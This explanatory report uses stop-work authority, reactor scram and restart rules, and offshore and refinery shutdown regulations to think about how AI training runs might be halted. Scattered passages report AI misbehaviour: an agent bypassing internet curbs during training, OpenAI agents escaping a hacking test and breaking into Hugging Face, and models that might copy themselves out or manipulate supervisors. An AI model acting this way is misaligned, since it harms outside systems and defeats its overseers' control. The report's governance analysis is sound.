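# Stop-work authority and reactor scram rules as models for halting AI training runs

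## What are a scram, stop-work authority and a halted training run?

Stop-work authority is a worker's standing right to halt an operation they judge unsafe, without a manager's approval. Factories, offshore oil rigs, rocket launch sites and nuclear plants all have versions of it. At a nuclear plant, the rapid shutdown of a reactor is called a scram. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) want engineers to have the same kind of authority, so that anyone who sees a model behaving dangerously during training could halt the training run immediately. Whether this would work for AI, especially in a laboratory owned jointly by several governments, depends on how the older industries handle the stop, the restart and the treatment of the person who stopped the work.

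On 13 August 2026, for example, Unit 1 of the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida was running at full power when three of its control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the chain reaction, dropped into the core. An operator shut the reactor down by hand. The plant's licensee told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that all systems then responded normally, according to WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026), and the NRC classed the event as a non-emergency. The unit was back at full power by 17 August, as Hatfield (2026) reported in *'No cause for worry'*. Donald Wall, a nuclear engineering professor at the University of Florida, said people living nearby had no reason for alarm.

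The US Navy goes further and gives this power to its most junior people, despite its steep hierarchy. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers through training and out to sea. The carriers were examples of what researchers now call high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck, they found, has both the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations at once, "under the proper circumstances", without asking a superior. Sailors have this authority because events on the deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Officers may later review and even criticise the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The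 navigation bridge works under more formal rules, though Roberts thought it would benefit from a rule like the flight deck's.

Writers on AI have borrowed from such arrangements since at least 2023. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cited the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to pause the line. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cited both the cord and stop-work programmes in a design for an AI project under the US government.

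### Stopping the work and refusing to do it

The NRC's *Scram* defines a scram as a sudden reactor shutdown, usually achieved by pushing the control rods quickly into the core. Either the operator or an automatic system may start a scram, which engineers also call a reactor trip. Stop-work authority is permission to halt work, and an operator who trips a reactor by hand is exercising a form of it. When the plant's protection system trips the reactor, nobody is exercising any authority, because the designers made the decision years earlier, when they chose the limit that triggers a trip.

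The right to refuse is much narrower than stop-work authority. It lets a worker decline a dangerous task, but everyone else's work continues. A welder who refuses to enter a tank that may hold gas has protected himself, but the foreman can still ask someone else. If the welder also has stop-work authority, nobody enters until the tank is safe. American law is clearer on refusal, and federal law does not formally contain stop-work authority. Hastings-Woodhouse cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*, a 1980 court ruling under which an employer may not penalise workers who refuse a job because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. She adds that a similar right would let a contractor on an AI project decline their own duties but would not halt the project.

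In practice, people often treat the right to refuse hazardous work and the authority to stop a site as the same thing. Hastings-Woodhouse describes stop-work programmes as letting employees voice concerns and refuse hazardous work without fear of retaliation, which falls short of letting them stop a site. The difference is large for AI, because a training run continues when an engineer refuses to work on it.

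In this report, halt authority means the power to stop an AI training run or an AI system already in use. A safety team that can only warn the chief executive or recommend a stop does not have halt authority, even if the chief executive takes its advice seriously. Restart authority is the power to let the operation resume, and it usually belongs to someone other than the person who stopped it.

### Who or what makes the decision

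Stops also differ by where the decision comes from: a worker, a machine at a preset limit, a manager, or a regulator.

Workers can stop a reactor quickly. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 15, 2026* (2026), one plant reported that a control rod assembly dropped to the bottom of the core at 3:39 a.m. and that workers manually tripped the reactor at 3:41. The reactor was starting up at 1 percent power, so little energy was at stake, but two minutes was too short to convene anyone. The plant filed the trip under a rule for reports due within four hours, so the regulator hears about such a stop after it has happened.

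Automatic shutdown systems act on a measurement. A reactor described in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025) tripped automatically from 74 percent power on a "negative rate trip", which shuts a reactor down when its power falls too fast. Many plants can be shut down either automatically or by workers, and the workers may act first. At the Columbia Generating Station in Washington state, both of the pumps that push water through the core stopped, and staff shut the reactor down at 2:49 a.m. The plant's operator told The Spokesman-Review, in *Northwest's only nuclear power plant shut down after problem detected*, that the plant would have shut down automatically if they had not. The workers' decision added some margin but probably did not change the outcome.

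O'Brien and colleagues give a sensible rule for dividing the work between automatic stops and people in AI. Automatic stops suit failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and limits that a company wants to enforce without exception. People have to cover the cases that the monitoring misses or that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. There are likely to be many such cases, since nobody has a full list of the ways an AI model can go wrong.

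Managers stop things for reasons that a worker at a console may not see, such as public reaction or legal exposure. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that these decisions were easier because few users depended on either system yet. A single episode can also involve several kinds of stop. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a training run at OpenAI in September 2026 did not stop automatically as expected, that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, and that the company then paused other work on its most capable models.

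A regulator or another arm of government stops an operation from outside, by legal order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the most prominent AI case so far. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known. The company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, once it had trained a filter that blocked the method. The government relied on export-control powers because the United States had no law written for stopping an AI system.

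### What there is to stop in an AI laboratory

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine what output it gives for any input. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting hours to months, that adjusts them. Large numbers of chips in a data centre repeat one cycle: the model produces an output, software measures how far it fell short, and the software shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have done better. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which a halted run can resume. (Some writers on AI policy, Hastings-Woodhouse among them, use "checkpoint" for a point at which a board must approve the next stage. Here it always means the saved copy.)

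In the first and longest part of training, a language model mostly learns to predict text and has no means of doing anything else. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model acts and receives a score, and the software adjusts it to score higher next time. The model may run code or search for documents while it trains, for example to fix a program or find a fact. A model that acts can do damage before its training is finished, which is why a training run may need an emergency stop. In the worst cases Hastings-Woodhouse lists, a sufficiently powerful model might copy itself off the company's machines during training or manipulate the people who supervise it.

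Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether by outside customers or the laboratory's own staff. A model that no customer has seen may already be writing the laboratory's code. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several ways of "shutting down" a deployed model: pulling it from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, and barring any new release until an independent review approves one. A company can also take less drastic steps, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of requests or removing the model's tools. All these measures require the company to control access to the model, so it cannot use them to halt a copy whose parameters outsiders hold.

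### Why a joint laboratory would need the authority in advance

A joint AI lab is a proposed laboratory that several states would own and govern together to work on the most advanced AI. Its member governments would presumably want a say in any decision to stop the main project, because they would be paying for it. They would have to hear the evidence, consult their own experts and ministers, and then agree with each other. A reasonable guess is that this would take weeks, but it is only a guess because no such laboratory exists.

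In vaccine trials, restarting tends to take longer than pausing. When a participant falls ill, the company or the trial's safety board can pause the trial on its own. O'Brien and colleagues recount that after such a pause in one of its COVID-19 trials, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue. If a joint laboratory also needed its members' agreement to stop, it would delay the stop, where delay does the most harm.

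Governments sometimes act quickly. The United States issued its order against Anthropic three days after the public release of one of the models, but it was using powers it already claimed and had no partners to persuade.

How fast a halt must come depends on the danger, and the evidence on this is thinner. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. A less exotic case comes from July 2026, when some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools) got out of an internal test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Perez's account, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents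 four days later. A committee of governments would have been too late to stop that attack, as would an engineer with full authority to halt the test who hadn't noticed what the agents were doing.

The argument for granting authority in advance is therefore the same as on a flight deck. When events can move faster than the chain of command, leaders have to decide beforehand who may act without them. The argument is strong if dangerous behaviour in training can become irreversible within hours. If the dangers build up over weeks, engineers could ask their managers for a halt and lose little by waiting, and the laboratory would avoid the risk that a mistaken or malicious employee stops its work.

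### Five questions for comparing arrangements

A stop button is not enough by itself. Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice, which requires someone with the authority to act, evidence that others will accept, and a rule for what happens next. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified when operation may resume. He also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for AI agents. These proportions are rough because language models did the classifying, but they suggest that authority is only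 part of the problem, since a person may have every right to halt an agent and no working means of doing it.

Five questions, close to those Perez asks, help compare a reactor, an oil rig and an AI laboratory.

1. **Who may stop?** It may be anyone present, as on the carrier's deck, or only a trained operator, a manager or a government. Wider authority catches more dangers and produces more false halts, which are stops that later review finds were not needed.
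2. **On what sign?** A machine needs a number. A person can act on judgement, but then someone has to say how much doubt is enough. The Navy's phrase about proper circumstances leaves a good deal to the sailor.
3. **What exactly stops?** The trip at St. Lucie stopped one reactor and left its neighbour alone. It did not stop the heat that the fuel goes on giving off, and the plant had to keep removing that heat with steam and feedwater. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm without continued intervention, and a freshly tripped reactor has not quite reached it. In AI the answer could be one training run, every run in the building, or a model that customers are using.
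4. **Who may restart?** If the person who stopped the work can also restart it, a manager can lean on that person to do so within the hour. If restarting takes the consent of many parties, people may hesitate to stop at all.
5. **What protects the person who stopped it?** Staff who expect punishment for a false halt will keep quiet, which is known as a chilling effect. The carrier's answer was a custom that every sailor knew. Elsewhere it may be a statute, a contract or nothing.

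## Who may shut down a reactor, and who may restart it?

At an American nuclear plant, the operator at the controls may shut down the reactor without asking anyone. More senior people decide whether to restart it, after a review. Engineers and regulators have revised these arrangements several times since the 1950s, usually after something went wrong, so they have learned much about how a shutdown can fail.

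### How a scram works

A reactor's protection system uses sensors to measure quantities such as pressure, temperature, neutron levels and the depth of the cooling water. Designers set a limit for each quantity and install several sensors with separate wiring, so that one broken sensor can't cause a scram or prevent one. Engineers call each sensor and its wiring a channel. A common design has four channels and starts a scram when any two show that the reactor has passed the limit.

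Some simple arithmetic shows why designers like this arrangement. Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real danger and a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false signal, and that the channels fail independently of each other. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The system misses a danger only if at least three of the four channels miss it, and the chance of that is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

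or about 4 in a million. It scrams needlessly if at least two channels give a false signal together, which has a chance of about 6 in 10,000. A single sensor would make each mistake 1 time in 100, so voting reduces both the missed dangers and the false halts. Staff can also take one channel out of service for testing and still have three that work. But the calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If a technician sets all four to the same wrong limit, voting does not help.

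The next step differs between the two main types of American reactor. *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes both. (David Lochbaum is a nuclear engineer who was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry.) In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The protection system signals two electrical switches, the reactor trip breakers, and either can cut the current to the magnets. Without current, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core. A power failure has the same effect.

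In a boiling water reactor the rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. Each rod is attached to a piston, and a scram pushes the rod in by sending high-pressure water to one side of the piston and letting water out from the other. All the rods should be in within about five seconds. Operators can also start a scram by hand, typically by pressing two buttons on the control panel.

After the control rods go in, radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power. It falls below 1 percent within a day, but a large reactor may still be giving off more than 10 megawatts then, so pumps have to keep water moving over the fuel. An NRC event notice (2005) describes a scram in which every rod went in, but the water level fell to about 90 inches above the fuel and backup systems had to pump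 more in. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Nuclear Inspection* concerns the River Bend plant in Louisiana, which lost its shutdown cooling while relying on a single pump after an unplanned shutdown from full power.

The worst American example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor scrammed successfully but its core melted anyway. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*, reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. Operators can still scram a reactor without hesitation because the plant has cooling systems and written procedures for what follows.

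### What the rules let an operator do

Reactor operators in the United States hold a federal licence in their own name. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did not want to issue these licences. In 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that pulling the wrong lever might concern the public as well as the company, and Congress wrote licensing into the law. At first an applicant only had to pass a test and a medical examination. According to the NRC, after Three Mile Island the agency raised the overall pass mark from 70 to 80 percent. It also required two senior operators on each crew instead of one, and a technical adviser to help them in abnormal conditions.

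The operator's authority to shut down a reactor is set out in an industry standard, ANSI N18.7 (also numbered ANS-3.2). The 1976 edition gives operators both the authority and the responsibility to shut the reactor down when they judge that its safety is in jeopardy, or when a reading has passed the limit for an automatic scram and no scram has followed. An operator therefore does not need an instrument reading to justify a shutdown.

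A professional society cannot bind a power company, so the standard applies to plants indirectly. NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978) accepts the standard as a way to meet federal rules on quality assurance. The guide's list of subjects for written procedures includes "Authorities and Responsibilities for Safe Operation and Shutdown". The guide is only advice, but plants commonly commit to it in their licences, and the NRC can then enforce the commitment. The 2013 version endorsed a newer edition of the standard and let existing plants keep using the 1978 version.

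The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for the agency's inspectors, describes how a typical plant puts this into practice. An operator who wants to change the reactor's power during normal operation needs the unit supervisor's approval. A second licensed operator should check the action, and a senior operator must oversee it. In an emergency, one operator can shut down the reactor without the supervisor's approval. The NRC also expects all licensed operators to take conservative action in abnormal conditions, "including manual scram".

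This authority is narrower than that on a carrier's flight deck, where the most junior sailor may suspend operations. A maintenance worker at a nuclear plant cannot walk up to the panel and scram the reactor. Most people need permission to enter the control room, and the operator at the controls decides who may approach the panel. Under the practices the NRC describes, workers should stop their own task when they do not understand something. They can warn the control room about a wider danger, but a licensed operator decides whether to shut down. This reduces the chance of a needless scram, but it relies on the operator to take the warning seriously.

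In an emergency, a plant may need to do something its licence forbids. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows reasonable action that departs from the licence conditions or technical specifications if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. A reactor operator can stop the reactor on their own judgement, but needs this approval to depart from the plant's rules. A laboratory could likewise let staff halt a run on their own judgement, but require senior approval for actions such as switching off its monitoring to deal with an emergency.

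The NRC issued a policy statement on the conduct of operations in 1989, after it learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. In the statement, the NRC reminded licensed operators that their first responsibility is to keep the reactor in a safe condition at all times. This gave operators no new power to shut down a reactor, but it told them that the NRC would expect them to choose safety if it conflicted with their employer's production targets.

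No international body licenses operators in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety requirements for operating nuclear plants (SSR-2/2) and a guide to the conduct of operations (SSG-76), but national governments decide how much of them to write into law. A laboratory owned by several states would have to settle which regulator, if any, backed its engineers.

### When the stop itself fails

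On 28 June 1980, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were shutting the reactor down for a planned outage. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, recounts that they reduced the power to 35 percent and pressed the two scram buttons. Of the reactor's 185 control rods, 76 did not go all the way in, and the chain reaction continued. Six minutes later an operator pressed the buttons again, which left 59 rods partly out. A third attempt, two minutes after that, left 47. All the rods were finally in after a fourth scram another six minutes later. (Lochbaum describes that last scram as automatic, though in his 2015 account an operator started it by hand.)

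Each of the 185 rods had its own piston, but the pistons for each half of the core drained into a shared pipe and tank. Engineers believe that a blocked drain had left one of these shared systems partly full of water before the scram, although nobody ever found the blockage. The first attempt filled the remaining space, and the rods on that side stopped moving. Water then drained slowly between attempts, so the rods moved a little further each time.

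The operators at Browns Ferry had all the authority they needed to shut down the reactor, and no manager interfered. Luckily, the reactor was already at reduced power, because a fourteen-minute shutdown could have been far too slow in an emergency at full power.

On 25 February 1983, during a startup of Unit 1 at Salem in New Jersey, low water in a steam generator set off the automatic scram signal, but neither trip breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear, after improper maintenance of the relays that should have opened the breakers. Lochbaum adds that the lubricant had effectively turned to glue. Either breaker alone could have dropped the rods, but the same poor maintenance had disabled both.

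The operators' command worked because it also energised a second device on the breakers, called a shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not use. If the command had relied only on the worn relays, it could have failed however alert the operators were. A person is therefore a much better backup when their command takes a different route through the equipment. The NRC later required plants of Salem's type to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well.

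Specialists had argued since the 1960s about whether such failures were likely. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to a federal advisory committee on reactor safety, pointed out that a single common cause could disable a whole protection system. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission set a target of less than one failure to scram with serious consequences outside the plant per 10 million years of reactor operation. Estimates of the failure rate for existing designs ranged from below the target to as high as once in 1,000 years, and Lochbaum notes that nobody had a good way to measure which was right. In 1977 a journal of the industry's research institute called the matter a "nonproblem", although reactors in Germany and at Hanford in Washington state had already failed to scram.

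The NRC adopted a rule on failed scrams in June 1984. In 2015 Lochbaum called the rule's fixes good but ten years late. By 2018 his view had changed, and he argued that repairs ordered immediately after Browns Ferry and Salem had already fixed most of the problem. In both accounts, the industry improved its equipment only after real failures. That is a reason to doubt any calculated reliability for a new kind of stop, at least until somebody has tried it many times under realistic conditions.

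### Who decides on a restart

Salem's breakers had already failed once that week, on 22 February, when they did not respond to an automatic signal. The operators tripped the reactor by hand, and nobody noticed that the automatic system had not worked. The plant restarted the reactor two days later with the fault still in place. NRC inspectors discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, the day after the second one. An operator who stops a reactor knows why they did so, but may not know about other faults.

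The NRC responded in July 1983 with Generic Letter 83-28, which required all plants to describe their programmes for analysing unscheduled shutdowns and determining when they could restart safely. Each plant also needed equipment to record and display enough data for staff to diagnose the cause before restart. The NRC asked companies to specify who would carry out the review and when they would consult an independent group before restarting, for example if nobody could positively identify the cause.

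The 1976 industry standard had already addressed restart in general terms. Before a reactor returns to power after a trip, plant staff must establish what happened, analyse the cause and determine that the reactor can operate safely. A senior operator must be present to direct the return to power. After Salem, plants had to be able to show how they would review a trip and what data they would use. A plant manager typically gives the final permission to restart.

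Restart authority therefore lies with more senior people, but they work for the same company, which loses income while the reactor is off. The company ordinarily restarts a reactor after a scram without NRC approval, though NRC inspectors based at the plants can object. Not having to wait for approval keeps ordinary stops short. The St. Lucie reactor, for example, was back at full power within four days. An operator who expects a delay of days rather than months has less reason to hesitate to shut the reactor down.

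After a serious failure, the NRC takes a larger role. It separately evaluated Salem before Unit 1 restarted in 1983. The regulator can also order the stop itself, as it did on 31 March 1987, when it shut down both operating units at Peach Bottom. Restarting them was slow. By March 1989 the company had greatly reduced its backlog of maintenance repairs, and it and the NRC had held nine public comment meetings on restart activities. *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a review by Congress's audit office, supported the agency's handling of the case but found that it needed criteria for such decisions. Even a mature regulator seems to have ordered a stop without deciding what would be enough to end it. Perez found the same omission in AI rules.

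Orders like the one at Peach Bottom are rare. Lochbaum (2016), in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*, complained that the NRC had not identified an unsafe reactor in nearly three decades. He took this as a sign that the regulator was reluctant to act, though there would also be fewer orders if plants were better run. Operators and automatic systems initiate nearly all shutdowns.

### When stopping made the danger worse

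On 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was running a test at low power. The operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep the reactor going. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move in, but the power surged and destroyed the reactor within seconds.

The design of the rods helps explain this. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water beneath it. When a scram started the rod down, the graphite forced this water out of the bottom of the core. This added reactivity, meaning that it pushed the chain reaction towards growth, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

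In its 1992 report, INSAG-7, the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group re-examined the Chernobyl accident and concluded that inserting the fully withdrawn rods was probably a decisive contributing factor. Tests at another Soviet plant had revealed the problem in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it and the Chernobyl operators did not know about it.

Earlier accounts put more weight on the operators' conduct. NRC's *Task CH1*, which draws on the agency's 1989 review, cites serious violations of procedure, bypassed safety systems and a failure to understand the reactor's basic physics. It also describes the pressure on the crew, who would have had to wait more than a year for another chance to run the test. INSAG-7 shifted much of the responsibility to the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. The two explanations are compatible, because the wish to finish the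 test helped keep the reactor running until it reached a condition in which the shutdown system was itself dangerous.

A right to stop at any time would not have removed that danger. The crew needed to know that the emergency stop worked badly with the rods withdrawn, and to use it much earlier. Designers of any emergency stop should therefore test it under the unusual conditions where people are most likely to use it, as well as in normal operation.

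### Does counting scrams make operators hesitate?

Scrams usually follow a fault, so regulators use them as a rough measure of how well a plant runs. The NRC has an indicator called "unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours". A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is about 80 percent of a year. The plant calculates its score over the previous four quarters:

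score = 7,000 × number of unplanned scrams ÷ number of critical hours.

A score above 3 takes the plant out of the best of four colour bands and can bring extra inspections. A score above 6 puts it in the second-worst band, and a score above 25 puts it in the worst. For a reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours, three scrams give a score of 2.6 and four give 3.5. The average American reactor scrammed 8 times in 1980, according to Lochbaum, and fewer than 2 times a year by 1992. The 1980 average would have scored above 6 on the present measure even if the reactor had run for every hour of the year.

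The indicator counts both manual and automatic scrams. When the NRC introduced it in 2000 as part of a new oversight system, people in the industry worried that operators might hesitate to scram a reactor if doing so counted against their plant. The NRC tried out a replacement in response, but eventually kept an indicator that includes manual scrams.

The incentive to hold back from a manual scram is probably weaker than the critics feared. An operator who sees an automatic scram coming gains nothing by waiting for it, because both kinds count the same. The temptation to wait is greatest when the crew thinks it can bring the reactor back under control without a scram. If manual scrams were left out of the count, a crew that expected an automatic scram could press the button first to keep the event off the plant's record. Pressing early would often be safer, but the indicator would no longer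 show how often the plant got into trouble.

Operators do sometimes wait too long. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grand Gulf* describes a case at a Mississippi plant where the reactor's power swung up and down by more than 10 percent. Training and procedures should have led the operators to shut it down by hand, but they did not, and the automatic system scrammed the reactor. The operators hesitated, or at least judged poorly, but the case does not show that the indicator was the cause. They may have expected the swings to settle. Evidence on the indicator's effect is hard to collect because a scram that an operator considered and decided against leaves little trace.

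The threshold offers some protection because a plant that runs for most of the year can scram two or three times and stay in the best band. One cautious scram therefore need not bring extra inspections. An AI laboratory that counts its halts could similarly allow a few before adding scrutiny, and could judge a team by the faults behind the halts rather than by who pressed the button.

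## How do factories, refineries, offshore rigs and launch sites share out the power to stop?

A reactor operator can shut down a plant on their own judgement, but most American workers have no such power. Federal law lets them refuse a dangerous task, a right established in a case that began with a death at an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980) describes a fatal fall at a Whirlpool factory. Overhead conveyors carried parts around the factory, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers had to clear the screen and sometimes stepped onto it. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. Whirlpool began installing heavier mesh in 1973, but on 28 June 1974 a man fell to his death through a section that still had the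 old mesh. The company then forbade workers to step on the screen or its frame.

Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe and complained to the plant's managers. When they asked how to reach the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the plant's safety director gave them the contact details but told them they "had better stop and think". The next night their foreman told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's order. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

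The Court unanimously upheld a federal regulation that protects such a refusal only when the worker acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position must also see a real danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to go through the usual enforcement channels. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to fix the problem. Otherwise, an employer may ordinarily discipline someone who refuses to work because of a hazard.

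Even when their refusal was justified, Deemer and Cornwell could not make the company repair the screen. The employer also does not have to pay workers for the time they refuse to work, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) points out.

The government's power to stop work is limited too. When Congress wrote the underlying law, it rejected a proposal to let the Labor Department temporarily shut down all or part of a plant in imminent danger. An OSHA inspector who finds such a danger can warn everyone and recommend action, but the department has to ask a federal court for an order. The ordinary route, a citation, is slower. OSHA cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company six more months to correct the problem.

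An engineer worried about a training run could rarely use the right to refuse, because the engineer is not usually the one in danger.

### Everyone may stop, but one person restarts

Offshore oil workers have much more power. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government required offshore companies to adopt safety management programmes, and in 2013 it added stop-work authority to the required programmes. The rule, 30 CFR 250.1930 in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each company to give all personnel, including contractors' staff, both the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

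Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, though they can argue about it afterwards. The person in charge of the job is responsible for stopping it in an orderly and safe way, so one person can decide that work must stop while another works out how. An orderly stop matters on a rig because a crew cannot walk away from a well under pressure.

The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), wrote in the Federal Register (2013) that the authority covers the specific task or activity that poses the danger. A worker who sees a frayed crane cable can stop the lift, but this does not by itself shut down the platform. Some commenters wanted the programme to stay voluntary, since workers in past accidents had hesitated to stop for fear of reprisal. BSEE answered that a mandatory programme was needed to make everyone aware of their responsibility. Others pointed out that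 most offshore work is somewhat dangerous and asked BSEE to limit the authority to "significant" dangers. BSEE declined because significance is hard to measure, but it left companies some freedom to decide which activities and risks their programmes should cover.

The authority to restart work belongs to one person, who holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility. Under the companion rule, 30 CFR 250.1931, the company must identify this person, and everyone on the facility must know who it is, including when the role changes hands. If several facilities are working together, such as a mobile drilling rig beside a fixed platform, one person must hold this authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective. BSEE rejected a commenter's suggestion to let the immediate task supervisor restart the work, because the person with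 ultimate authority is responsible for safety across the facility.

That person may restart the work if they decide that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". The words "does not exist" allow them to conclude that the worker was wrong. The rule doesn't require them to wait, get a second opinion or talk to the worker who called the stop. Someone must record the decision in writing "as soon as practicable", which could be after work has resumed. A manager under pressure could therefore undo a stop within minutes. The rule does at least ensure that the work stops first and that everyone knows who let it restart.

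The Code of Federal Regulations also has a looser rule for the US Department of Energy's contractors, who run most of its national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites. Under 10 CFR 851.20, a worker may decline a task that puts them at imminent risk of death or serious harm if there is too little time for normal procedures. A worker may also stop work on discovering that employees face imminently dangerous conditions "or other serious hazards", even if the worker is not personally at risk.

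Workers must use the authority in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures. The rule does not define "justifiable", so a worker may reasonably wonder who will judge the stop afterwards. It is also unclear whether time must be short before a worker may stop work. The paragraph on managers' duties applies that condition to both refusing and stopping work, but the paragraph on workers' rights applies it only to refusing.

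The rule leaves who may restart work to each contractor's own safety programme, which the head of the local Energy Department office approves. If the office neither approves nor rejects the programme within 90 days, it takes effect. Two sites could therefore follow the same federal rule and have quite different restart procedures.

The Energy Department rule's biggest limit as a model for AI is that it gives employees no right to stop work over hazards that only outsiders face. If an AI laboratory copied its wording, an engineer could stop work over an electrical fault in the data centre but would have no clear right to halt a model that was breaking into another company's computers. The offshore wording would come closer to covering the second case, because it includes harm beyond the people on the rig.

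### Recommending a shutdown and ordering one

California divides the authority differently in its oil refineries. Its refinery standard, 8 CCR 5189.1, which the state adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, has three steps. The California Department of Industrial Relations gives the text:

1. Any employee, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
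2. Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that the operator shut it down, partially or completely.
3. The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

This division probably exists because shutting down a refinery unit can itself be dangerous. The equipment holds hot, flammable liquids and gases under pressure, and operators have to cool, isolate and empty it in the right order. Someone who closes the wrong valve in a hurry could cause the release they were trying to prevent. A maintenance worker may be the first to notice a leak but may not know what is happening in the rest of the unit.

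The operator therefore needs training and written instructions as well as authority. Employers must set the requirements for qualified operators and test whether employees meet them. The operating procedures must grant the authority to shut down and list the conditions that require an emergency shutdown. The operator may act before a danger becomes imminent, because the standard requires only a "process safety hazard", meaning roughly a danger from the refining process itself, such as an explosion or toxic release. This threshold is lower than the offshore rule's, but far fewer people may act on it.

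The standard makes it harder to justify running a process when there is a leak. Before employees may go near the leak, the employer must isolate the leaking equipment, shut down and depressurise the process, or have a defined procedure for handling the leak that is at least as safe as a shutdown. A manager who wants to keep the unit running must be able to show such a procedure.

The weak point is the recommendation in the second step. The employer must document it, so there is a record if the operator ignores a good warning, but the stop-work clause does not require the operator to reply or explain a refusal. The same standard has stricter rules for responding to other safety concerns. An employer who receives a written hazard report, even an anonymous one, must answer in writing within 30 days. An employer who rejects a recommendation from a formal hazard analysis must show in writing that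 it rests on factual errors, is irrelevant to process safety or is infeasible for reasons beyond cost alone.

California has stricter rules for refinery restarts. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the employer must carry out a safety review before putting highly hazardous materials back into the process. The review must confirm that the equipment works, the procedures are adequate and affected staff have been trained. Managers still run the refinery, but the review must include an operating employee who currently works in the unit, so someone who will work beside the equipment helps decide whether it is ready.

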